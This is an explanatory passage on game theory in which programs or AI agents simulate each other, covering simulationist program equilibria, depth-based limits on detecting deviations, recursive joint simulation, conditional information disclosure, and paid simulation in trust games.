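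Without this restriction on inputs, a program could have its opponent compare texts for it. The parity checker from the earlier example cooperates only with programs whose text has an even number of characters. Suppose Row's program runs Column's program against this parity checker and copies the result. If Column submits an ε-grounded FairBot, it usually runs the parity checker on its own text and returns the result. Column could then lose Row's cooperation by adding a space to its program, even though Row's program never reads Column's code.

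Two differently worded FairBots do at least differ slightly in behaviour. With three players, unrestricted inputs would let programs distinguish even opponents that give the same output on every input. Cooper and colleagues construct an example along these lines:

1. Player 2's program stores a text, X. It runs Player 1's program with two inputs, Player 3's program and X, and copies the result.
2. Player 1's program runs Player 2's program but replaces its own text in the input with a comparer, which cooperates only if its two inputs are identical.
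3. The comparer therefore receives Player 3's program and X, and Player 2's program returns its answer.

Player 1's program can now detect whether Player 3 submitted exactly X. Players 1 and 2 have together rebuilt CliqueBot, even though each of their programs uses the others only by running them. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld describes this as a way to smuggle the dependence on text back in.

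### Running the opponent twice

Some simulationist programs do better than π-bots. In the trust game, Player 2 can submit a program that is always fair, and Player 1 can submit one that runs it twice and sends the money only if it is fair both times. The two runs use separate random numbers, such as the odd and even entries of Player 1's sequence. Player 2's program doesn't simulate anything, so both programs finish. Player 1 gets $4, the most the game offers, so Player 1 has no reason to deviate.

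Suppose Player 2 instead submits a program that is fair with probability f. When the money arrives, Player 2 averages 6 − 4f. Player 1's program runs Player 2's twice, so Player 2 averages f²(6 − 4f) overall. With only one run, the overall average would be f(6 − 4f).

| Probability of being fair (f) | Player 2's average, one run | Player 2's average, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
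| 0.9 | $2.16 | $1.94 |
| 0.75 | $2.25 | $1.69 |
| 0.5 | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| 0 | $0.00 | $0.00 |

With one run, Player 2 does best by being greedy a quarter of the time. With two runs, Player 2 does best by always being fair, so the programs form an equilibrium.

The number of runs needed to deter greed depends on how much Player 2 gains from it. If Player 2 keeps v dollars by being fair and g more by being greedy, m runs are enough when m is at least g/v, which is 4/2 = 2 in this game. Oesterheld points out in Filan's interview that if only one player simulates, that player could run the other's program 10,000 times. In this game, that would deter greed worth up to $20,000.

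Two programs can't do this to each other, because the runs would multiply. The trust game avoids the problem because only Player 2 is tempted to deviate, so only Player 1 has to check. Player 2's program is always at time step 0 and Player 1's at time step 1, whereas π-bots with the same ε all draw their time steps from the same distribution.

Cooper and colleagues take two ideas from this example. A program can collect several independent samples of another program's action, as long as each sample is at an earlier time step than its own. The players can also use different distributions of time steps, depending on who needs to monitor whom.

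### Programs that threaten never to finish

A limit on simulationist programs has to exclude one kind of threat, which is possible because the definition of equilibrium used here compares a program only with alternatives that finish running.

In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose Column submits CooperateBot. Row's program runs Column's program, defects if it gets "cooperate" and loops forever if it gets "defect". Row earns 5 and Column earns 0. Column would prefer to switch to DefectBot, but Row's program would then never finish, so the definition excludes that option, along with any program that sometimes defects. The pair therefore counts as an equilibrium, although Column could secure 1 by defecting in the base game.

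Cooper and colleagues close the loophole by requiring that the programs finish with probability 1, and that they still do so if one player switches to any other program that finishes on every input on which the original does. DefectBot finishes on every input, so a switch to it is allowed, and Row's looping program fails the requirement. In a two-player game, each player can now always switch to a program that guarantees the minimax payoff, so equilibrium payoffs must again be individually rational.

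The π-bots pass because only the random numbers determine which simulations they start. Player 1's program in the trust game passes too, since it runs Player 2's program exactly twice regardless of the results.

### Simulation depth as a time step

Every simulationist program that meets this requirement has something like a time step, even if it wasn't designed with one. This is its simulation depth, the length of the longest chain of nested runs that it starts. The depth is 0 if the program runs nothing, 1 if it runs only programs that run nothing, and so on. For π-bots with a common ε, the depth equals the time step. The depth depends on a program's random numbers, so it can vary from game to game, and without shared randomness it varies independently for each player.

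A program can only start runs with a lower depth than its own. Cooper and colleagues use this to prove a limit on what the other players can detect. Suppose one player follows the agreed program at depths below some number t and deviates at depth t or more. The other programs can react to the deviation only at depth t + 1 or more.

The full theorem describes an imagined game in which each player privately draws a depth, learns the exact probabilities with which every other player would choose each action at every lower depth, and then acts. If simulationist programs can sustain certain payoffs in equilibrium, then some depth distributions and policies give the same payoffs in the imagined game. Under those policies, no player gains by following the policy only below some depth and playing a fixed, possibly random, strategy at that depth and above.

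The players in the imagined game learn exact probabilities, which a real program could only estimate by sampling. The theorem therefore applies no matter how many samples the programs take.

To prove it, Cooper and colleagues construct the deviator's program from the original one.

1. The deviator's program runs the original on the same input and measures its depth. If the depth is below t, it returns the original's action, and otherwise it plays the new strategy. If its input isn't exactly the other players' real programs, it always returns the original's action.
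2. This program finishes whenever the original does, so by the halting requirement all the programs still finish.
3. Consider another player's program with a depth of t or less. All the runs it starts have a depth below t. In those runs, the deviator's program returns the same actions as the original.
4. The deviator's program has a different text, but every program in those runs is simulationist and can't react to that. The other player's program therefore acts as if nobody had deviated.

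The restriction on inputs matters in the last step because a simulationist program that could supply its own copy of CliqueBot could detect the changed text at a low depth.

Pirate 1 tricked the π-bots by looking up a random number that π-bots never remove. Other simulationist programs could replace every random number they pass on, so that trick might fail against them. Basing the deviation on depth avoids this problem, because no program can start a run as deep as the run it is in.

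Oesterheld says in Filan's interview that most of the results for private randomness are complicated formulas, but he likes that some still fit this picture of players at different time steps.

### The pirates again

The three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects alone gets 14, unless both of the others hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose some simulationist programs could sustain full cooperation without shared randomness.

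Suppose Pirate 1 defects whenever his program's depth is at least t, where t is chosen so that the probability of this, a, is at least 3/4. The others can't deter him by defecting, because even if they always defected, he would get 14 in at least three-quarters of games and average at least 10.5. As with the π-bots, mixing the two punishments doesn't help, so the others have to hire lawyers.

Pirate 2's program can react only when its depth is at least t + 1. Let b be the probability of that, and suppose that Pirate 3 always hires a lawyer, which is the best case for deterring Pirate 1. When Pirate 2 hires one too, Pirate 1 gets 9, which is 1 less than he gets from full cooperation. When Pirate 2 doesn't, Pirate 1 gets 4 extra if he defects. The two programs' depths are independent, so Pirate 1 gains by deviating unless

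4a(1 − b) − b ≤ 0, and therefore b ≥ 4a/(4a + 1).

Since a is at least 3/4, this fraction is at least 3/4 too, and so is b.

Pirate 2 could therefore defect whenever his program's depth is at least t + 1, which also happens in at least three-quarters of games. He too gets 14 from defecting unless both other pirates hire lawyers. By the same reasoning, Pirate 1's depth must be at least t + 2 with probability at least 4b/(4b + 1), which is again at least 3/4.

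Pirate 1's program finishes, so the probability that its depth is at least t falls towards 0 as t grows. There must therefore be a largest t for which this probability is at least 3/4. But by the argument above, the probability is also at least 3/4 for t + 2, which is a contradiction.

Starting at t = 0 makes the contradiction easier to see. Every depth is at least 0, so a is 1. Pirate 2's depth must then be at least 1 with probability at least 0.8. This forces Pirate 1's depth to be at least 2 with probability at least 0.762, and Pirate 2's to be at least 3 with probability at least 0.753. These bounds approach 3/4 but never fall below it, so the pirates would need programs that often run forever.

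Tennenholtz's folk theorem covers full cooperation because it gives every pirate more than his minimax payoff and doesn't require correlated actions. Cooper and colleagues conclude that simulation-based programs can't achieve all the outcomes the theorem covers without shared randomness.

Tennenholtz's programs would succeed here because they compare texts. If Pirate 1 deviated, the other two pirates' programs would both detect it in every game, whatever their random numbers, and hire lawyers together. Programs that ignore differences in wording cannot coordinate a punishment this way.

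### Uneven depths

The depths in the theorem can have any distribution. A π-bot's time step has a geometric distribution, so each step is 1 − ε times as likely as the one before. Cooper and colleagues use a game between a government and 99 citizens to show that assuming a geometric distribution for every player would rule out too much.

The government chooses between democracy and dictatorship, and each citizen either pays taxes or evades them. If the government is democratic and everyone pays, all players get 0. The other payoffs are as follows:

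- A citizen who evades gets 1 under democracy and −10 under dictatorship. A citizen who pays under dictatorship gets −0.1.
- The government gets 1 from dictatorship unless all 99 citizens evade, in which case it gets −100 under either system.
- If some but not all citizens evade, a democratic government gets −10.

Suppose the players want democracy with everyone paying, and all the depths are geometrically distributed, possibly with a different ε for each player. A citizen could choose to evade only at very high depths. The government's response would then almost always come in games where that citizen was paying, and would reduce the citizen's payoff by only 0.1. To deter this, the government has to respond at least about ten times as often as the citizen evades. It can respond that often at every high depth only if its ε is smaller than the citizen's.

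But a government with a smaller ε can exploit the citizens. It can choose dictatorship from some depth onwards, setting that cutoff as high as it can while still choosing dictatorship in at least 93% of games. Each citizen then detects the change in fewer than 93% of games, and all 99 detect it in the same game less than once in 1,000 games. The government gains at least 0.15 on average, even if some citizens evade whenever it is democratic.

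Uneven depths avoid this conflict. For example, the government can act without simulating in 80% of games, while each citizen has a depth of exactly 1 in 99% of games. In the remaining games, the probability of each further depth falls by only 1% at a time. If the government always chooses dictatorship, every citizen detects it. If it does so only when it simulates, it gains in at most 20% of games. At least one citizen then detects the deviation and evades in about 63% of games, which lowers the government's payoff by 10 whenever it is democratic.

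The citizens can't gain either. The government detects constant evasion in about 20% of games, and its response then lowers the evader's payoff by about 10. A citizen who evades only at depths of 2 or more does so in at most 1% of games, and the government reacts almost 20 times as often as the citizen evades. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out democracy with everyone paying, but this doesn't prove that suitable programs exist.

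### What remains unknown

Nobody has a full description of the payoffs that simulationist programs can sustain without shared randomness. The theorem gives a necessary condition, but it covers only one kind of deviation and assumes that players know exact probabilities. An outcome could meet the condition and still be impossible for actual programs to sustain.

The gap remains even with two players, where nobody has to coordinate a punishment. In the prisoner's dilemma, if Row defects with probability p, Column has to punish with probability at least 2p/(3 + p). Starting from p = 1 and alternating between the players as before, the required probabilities fall towards 0, beginning with 0.5, 0.29, 0.17 and 0.11. Programs that finish can meet these requirements, which is why mutual cooperation is possible here but not among the pirates.

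Cooper and colleagues prove that the same approach works for a large class of two-player outcomes. Each player must get more than the minimax payoff, and any other pair of strategies must leave at least one player worse off. A third condition concerns small changes. For any pair of alternative strategies, the change in payoff when Row alone switches, plus the change when Column alone switches, must be negative for at least one player. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the alternative is defection, each player gains 2 from their own switch and loses 3 from the other's, so the sum is −1 for both.

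All such outcomes meet the theorem's condition, but it is not known whether simulationist programs can always sustain them. In an interview with Filan, Oesterheld mentions the two-player case as a concrete problem for anyone who wants to continue this work.

Cooper and colleagues sketch a program that might help answer it. The first number in each program's random sequence sets its time step, with a separate distribution for each player. Suppose a first number below 0.5 means time step 0 and one between 0.5 and 0.8 means time step 1. A program at time step 2 can then take three samples of an opponent at time step 1 by running it on three sequences. Each sequence starts with a number between 0.5 and 0.8 and continues with a different part of the simulating program's own sequence. The samples are independent, and each simulated opponent can run only programs at time step 0, so the process still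 ends.

The program would take many samples at early time steps, up to a fixed limit, to better estimate how an opponent randomises, and only one at each later step. The hope is that deviations at later steps are rare enough for the others to respond with whatever hurts the deviator most while everyone else keeps to the agreement.

The program also has to distinguish deviations from justified punishments. For each simulated action, it repeats the simulations that the agreed program would have run and checks whether that program would have acted the same way. If so, the action was justified and needs no punishment.

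Cooper and colleagues haven't proved what this program can sustain, but they hypothesise a link to a version of the imagined game in which players see a limited number of samples instead of exact probabilities. How far that version falls short of the limits set by their theorem is also an open question.

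## Games that give the players a simulator

In the models described so far, players simulate each other only by submitting programs that do so. Other models build simulation into the rules of the game. In some, a device helps all the players simulate each other, and in others, one player can pay to simulate the other.

### Watching the same game first

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider AI agents that watch a simulation of their own game before they act. A device copies both agents, has the copies play the prisoner's dilemma and shows the result to the originals. Only the originals' actions determine the payoffs, and the copies care only about those payoffs. This rules out threats against the copies themselves, such as the threat to torture simulated copies of a villain, which the philosopher Adam Elga discussed in 2004.

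If the simulated copies can't use the simulator too, mutual defection is still the only equilibrium outcome. An agent that has watched a simulation knows that it is an original and that nobody will react to its action, so it defects whatever the copies did. This is like playing the game twice when only the second round counts.

In the recursive version, the copies have the same device, so they may also watch a simulation, whose copies may watch another, and so on. Each time, the device refuses to simulate with a small probability ε, and the agents then have to act immediately. Suppose it runs two simulations, one inside the other, and then refuses:

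1. The agents in the inner simulation see nothing and act.
2. The agents in the outer simulation see those actions and act.
3. The real agents see both pairs of actions and act.

The agents have the same information as players in a three-round repeated game, where the inner simulation is round 1 and the real game is round 3. The device sets the number of rounds before anyone acts, while a repeated game sets it during play, but this doesn't matter because an agent never learns how many levels are above it. Both games last t rounds with probability (1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ε. If only the last round of the repeated game determines the payoffs, the same strategies therefore lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities.

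In an ordinary repeated game, players receive a payoff every round, but multiplying the expected total by ε gives the expected payoff from the last round alone, as with the shared-randomness π-bots. Average payoffs and Nash equilibria are therefore the same in both games, for any number of players. The folk theorem for repeated games also applies, so for small enough ε the agents can sustain any feasible payoffs that give everyone strictly more than their minimax payoff.

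Some of these outcomes are unfair. Suppose both players cooperate except when the number of simulations is divisible by 10, when Row defects and Column still cooperates, and both play grim trigger against any departure from this pattern. With ε = 0.01, Row defects in about 10.5% of games, so Row averages 3.21 and Column 2.69. Column accepts because refusing would lead to mutual defection. Kovarik and colleagues expect the device to help everyone in practice, because players have to agree to delegate their decisions to agents that it can simulate. Players who expected the device to leave them worse off would presumably refuse.

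### What an agent should believe

An agent that has watched some simulations doesn't know whether it is in one itself. With ε = 0.1, it should assign a probability of 10% to being real, 9% to being one level down, 8.1% to being two levels down and so on, however many simulations it has watched. A player in the repeated game has the same beliefs about how many rounds remain.

Philosophers often disagree about questions of where one is. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, someone wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss, without remembering any earlier waking. Philosophers disagree about what she should believe about the coin because she may be in the same state of knowledge twice. Agents with the simulation device avoid this problem when they choose an action, because the agents at each level have watched a different number of simulations. They would face it again if they had to consent to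 each simulation before seeing how many were below.

Most ways of assigning such beliefs therefore agree here. An exception is generalised single halfing, which gives less weight to possibilities in which the agent acts more often. It also gives odd results in ordinary repeated games. If a fair coin decides whether a game has one round or two, this method implies that a player in the first round should assign a probability of only 1/3 to there being a second.

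### A limit on depth, and doing without the device

The equivalence with repeated games also holds if the probability of a further simulation changes with depth. Suppose the device simulates with probability 0.8 each time, but never more than three times. The four possible rounds count for 20%, 16%, 12.8% and 51.2% of the payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that has watched three simulations knows that it is real and defects, so cooperation breaks down, as it does when the game is repeated with a known last round. In some other games, several rounds allow better outcomes than one, even when the limit is known.

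Shared-randomness π-bots don't need the device. Each program runs the simulations itself, and the shared random numbers ensure all the programs find the same history. Cooper and colleagues describe them, very roughly, as a decentralised version of joint simulation.

The device makes private randomness easier to handle. It runs each round once and shows everyone the result, so all the agents see the same actions, even random ones. The π-bots run their simulations separately, so they have to hide any action that may depend on private random numbers. With the device, the three pirates could sustain full cooperation for ε up to 1/5, even if each randomised privately, because any simulated defection would appear in both of the other pirates' histories and they would hire lawyers together.

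For the device to work, the agents must be unable to tell a simulation from the real game. This is sometimes easy to arrange. Kovarik and colleagues imagine that Alice and Bob will each give more to a charity if the other does, and authorise a trusted third party to donate up to $100,000 on behalf of each. Each submits a program that reads the amounts from the nested simulations and returns a new amount. The third party runs the simulations and donates what the real programs return. The programs receive only these numbers, so they can't detect a simulation unless the third party's computer has a security flaw.

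Simulation would be much harder if the programs had to donate from their owners' online bank accounts, because the third party would have to imitate the banks' systems convincingly. Cryptography might let the players run the simulation jointly without a third party, in a way that reveals nothing to anyone if one of them cheats.

### Disclosing information only to those who cooperate

In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) study games in which players have private information that they can prove to others. One of their examples is a dispute over territory. Country 1 proposes a division, and Country 2 either accepts it or goes to war. Only Country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak.

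Suppose the territory is worth 1, war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and Country 2 would win with probability 0.8 if strong and 0.2 if weak. A strong Country 2 therefore expects 0.7 from war and a weak one 0.1. If Country 1 offers 0.7, it always gets peace and keeps 0.3. If it offers 0.1, a weak Country 2 accepts, which leaves Country 1 with 0.9, but a strong one fights, and Country 1 expects 0.1. If the chance that Country 2 is strong is 25%, Country 1 expects 0.7 from the low offer, compared with 0.3 from the high one, so it makes the low offer and risks war.

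A strong Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors. But the inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defences, which Country 1 could then attack. Since Country 1 would offer no more than the 0.7 that Country 2 expects from war, Country 2 is better off fighting than admitting inspectors.

Conditional commitments solve this problem. Country 2 can commit to admitting inspectors only if Country 1 has committed not to attack the weak point and to offer 0.8 to a strong Country 2 and 0.1 to a weak one. If Country 2 is strong, each side then gets 0.1 more than it would in a war.

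DiGiovanni and Clifton's folk theorem shows that players can sustain payoffs in equilibrium with such commitments if and only if the payoffs meet two conditions. First, the payoffs must be feasible when the players know each other's information and can coordinate their random choices. Second, every player, whatever their private information, must get at least as much as the others could hold them to while keeping their own information secret from that player.

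In an earlier theorem by Forges (2013), players could make conditional commitments but couldn't prove their information, so an agreement had to ensure that no player gained by lying about it. The agreement between the two countries would not meet this condition, because a weak Country 2 would claim to be strong if there were no inspectors to prevent it.

The proof relies on commitments that, like CliqueBot, recognise each other exactly. To avoid this requirement, DiGiovanni and Clifton also extend the ε-grounded FairBot. Their program can return either an action or a decision about who receives its player's information. Usually, it runs the other programs to check whether they disclose and play their part in the agreement. If they do, it does the same. Otherwise, it punishes them.

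### A device that keeps the simulations in step

With several players, there are more runs, and DiGiovanni and Clifton synchronize them with the shared device mentioned earlier. It draws one random number between 0 and 1 for each level of nesting. Every run at a given level receives the number for that level and the number for the next level down. Its input doesn't include which level it is on, so it can't distinguish a simulation from the real game.

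The programs need two numbers because the agreed action may depend on everyone's private information. A FairBot can cooperate without running anyone, but a program in this game may first need the others to disclose their information. It checks the next level's number to see whether programs of the same kind will disclose there without running anything. If that number is below ε, the program requests the others' disclosures but cuts off any that tries to run another program. Two consecutive numbers below ε therefore end all the runs. With ε = 0.1, it takes 110 draws on average to get two in a row.

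Cutting programs off makes the method less tolerant, because it sometimes punishes a program that would have cooperated after a further simulation. A deviator can also gain a little when the programs cooperate without a full check. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore prove only that the programs form an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than

u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1)

by deviating, where u is the highest payoff in the game. If u is 5, this limit is about 1.17 for ε = 0.1 and 0.10 for ε = 0.01.

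Cooper and colleagues compare this construction with their own shared-randomness π-bots, which need no device to monitor the nesting and are not limited to cooperating or punishing. The π-bots' equilibria are exact, but their folk theorem excludes payoffs equal to a player's minimax payoff, which the approximate result for this construction includes.

Private information causes another problem when players can read each other's programs, because the code may reveal it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the information in a separate module that the other players can't see. Alternatively, AI agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would read each other's code and report only the resulting actions and permitted disclosures, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else.

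### Paying to simulate one opponent

Often only one player needs reassurance. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can learn what the other is about to do, in exchange for a fixed deduction from its own payoff. The simulating player then chooses its best response to that action.

In their example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If she trusts it and it cooperates, she and Bobble earn $25,000 each. If it defects, it takes all her savings and the profit. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

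| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Alice walks out in every equilibrium. Now suppose Bobble shares part of the AI's code, so Alice can pay $7,000 to find out whether the AI will cooperate.

If Alice always simulated, Bobble would always cooperate. But she would then want to save the $7,000 by trusting the AI without checking, and Bobble would want to defect. In the equilibrium with simulation, both therefore randomise:

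- Bobble's AI defects with probability d. Simulating saves Alice $100,000 when it does, and so is worth 100d on average. She is willing to randomise between simulating and trusting blindly only if this equals the cost of 7, so d is 7%.
- Alice trusts blindly with probability t. Bobble gets 25 by cooperating, whether or not she simulates, and 150t by defecting. These are equal when t is 1/6, so Alice simulates five times out of six.

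Alice averages $16,250 and Bobble $25,000, compared with nothing if she walks out. Walking out is still an equilibrium, because she has no reason to pay for a simulation if she expects the AI to defect.

When simulating Bobble takes less away from Alice's payoff, Bobble defects less often, and Alice gets all the benefit. She simulates just as often as before, because how often she does so depends only on Bobble's temptation to defect, which stays the same.

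| Cost of simulation | Alice simulates | AI defects | Alice's average | Bobble's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 83.3% | 2% | $22,500 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 83.3% | 7% | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 83.3% | 15% | $6,250 | $25,000 |

At $20,000, Alice's gain disappears, and at any higher cost she walks out.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players in a broad class of trust games, provided that simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount and there are no coincidences such as exact ties between payoffs. These are games in which both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the simulated player could commit to an action in advance. The only obstacle to cooperation is that the simulator can't trust the other player.

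Simulation has different effects in other games. In zero-sum games, it can help only the simulator. In some other games, it helps only the simulated player, and in others it harms both because cooperation depends on privacy. Some games reach their best outcome only when the simulation cost is above zero but not prohibitive.

### Learning only the probabilities

The simulated program might use random numbers that the simulator can't predict. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues (2025) therefore let the simulator learn only the probability of each action. In rock-paper-scissors, simulating a robot that chooses its move at random would reveal only that each move has probability 1/3. If the robot's owner instead chose at random among three robots, one that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that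 always plays scissors, simulating the chosen robot would reveal its move.

This weaker kind of simulation doesn't help in a simple trust game. Suppose Alice can lend money to Bob, who acts through a robot. If she trusts it, they get 20 each when it cooperates, and she loses 100 and Bob gains 100 when it defects. Both get nothing if she walks out. If Alice has simulated a robot that cooperates with probability c, she will trust it as long as

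20c − 100(1 − c) ≥ 0,

which means that c is at least 83.3%. Bob therefore has no reason to submit a more cooperative robot. But with a rate of 83.3%, Alice only breaks even by trusting, so she can't recover the cost of simulating, however small it is. She never simulates, and the only equilibrium is for her to walk out.

This changes if Alice can also trust the robot partially, by choosing a safer arrangement that reduces both the profit and what the robot can steal, assuming the robot can't tell which arrangement she has chosen. Each cell gives Alice's payoff first.

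| | Alice trusts fully | Alice trusts partially | Alice walks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot cooperates** | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Robot defects** | −100, 100 | −25, 25 | 0, 0 |

Alice now prefers full trust to partial trust only if the robot cooperates at least 88.2% of the time. Bob wants full trust, so he has a reason to submit a robot that cooperates at that rate. With this robot, Alice's average payoff is about 5.9, so she can give up some of it to simulate.

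If Alice must give up 2 units of payoff to simulate, there is an equilibrium in which Bob submits the 88.2% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always defects the rest of the time. Alice simulates about 31% of the time, then fully trusts the 88.2% robot or walks out if the robot always defects. Otherwise, she chooses partial trust without simulating. Her average payoff is about 3.4 and Bob's is about 17.2, so both do better than if she walked out.

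This works only because the robot can't see how far Alice trusts it. If it could, Bob could submit one that always defects under partial trust, which would make partial trust useless to her. Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that learning probabilities creates no equilibrium that is better for both players if the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting. (They assume that the simulated player never chooses a response when another would be better for both.)

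They also find that this kind of simulation does help both players in many games with different levels of trust, provided the simulated player gains enough from full trust, and in some games where the players have to coordinate as well as trust each other. In games that involve only coordination, it can reduce mismatches but doesn't improve on successful coordination.

Learning less can even help. Suppose Bob has to protect his profits with a password after cooperating. If Alice could predict his robot's exact choice, she could learn the password and steal the money, so Bob wouldn't cooperate. If she learns only the probabilities, a random password keeps his profits safe.

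There is probably no simple test for whether this kind of simulation helps. Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether it creates an equilibrium better for both players than every equilibrium without it. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time as the cases get larger. The problem is still NP-hard if the question is only whether one player does better, or whether the players' total payoff is higher.

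### Comparing the assumptions

| Model | Who simulates | What they learn | Who supplies the random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-randomness π-bots | Every program | Everyone's simulated actions, except those that may depend on private random numbers | A shared source sets the depth, and programs may also randomise privately |
| Recursive joint simulation | A device, for all players | Everyone's simulated actions | The device sets the depth, and the players randomise privately |
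| Conditional disclosure | Every program | What the others disclose and do one level down | A shared device sets the depth, and a shared signal coordinates actions |
| Paid simulation of actions | One player | The opponent's real action | The opponent, but the simulator can predict them |
| Paid simulation of probabilities | One player | The opponent's probabilities | The opponent, and the simulator can't predict them |

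In the models with nested simulations, players cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma because a simulated action can change what the opponent does in the real game. Shared random numbers alone aren't enough. If the players only see a common signal, such as a traffic light, each still does better by defecting whatever the signal shows.

When only one player simulates, no such nesting is necessary, but the result depends on whether that player can commit to a response. In the trust game where Player 1's program ran Player 2's twice, it sent the money only if Player 2's program was fair both times. Against a program that was fair 90% of the time, it would have kept the money in 19% of games, even though sending it would have been profitable on average. Alice can't make such a threat, because once she has paid for the simulation, she does whatever is best for her. In the simple trust game, Bob's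 robot can therefore defect one time in six and still keep her trust.
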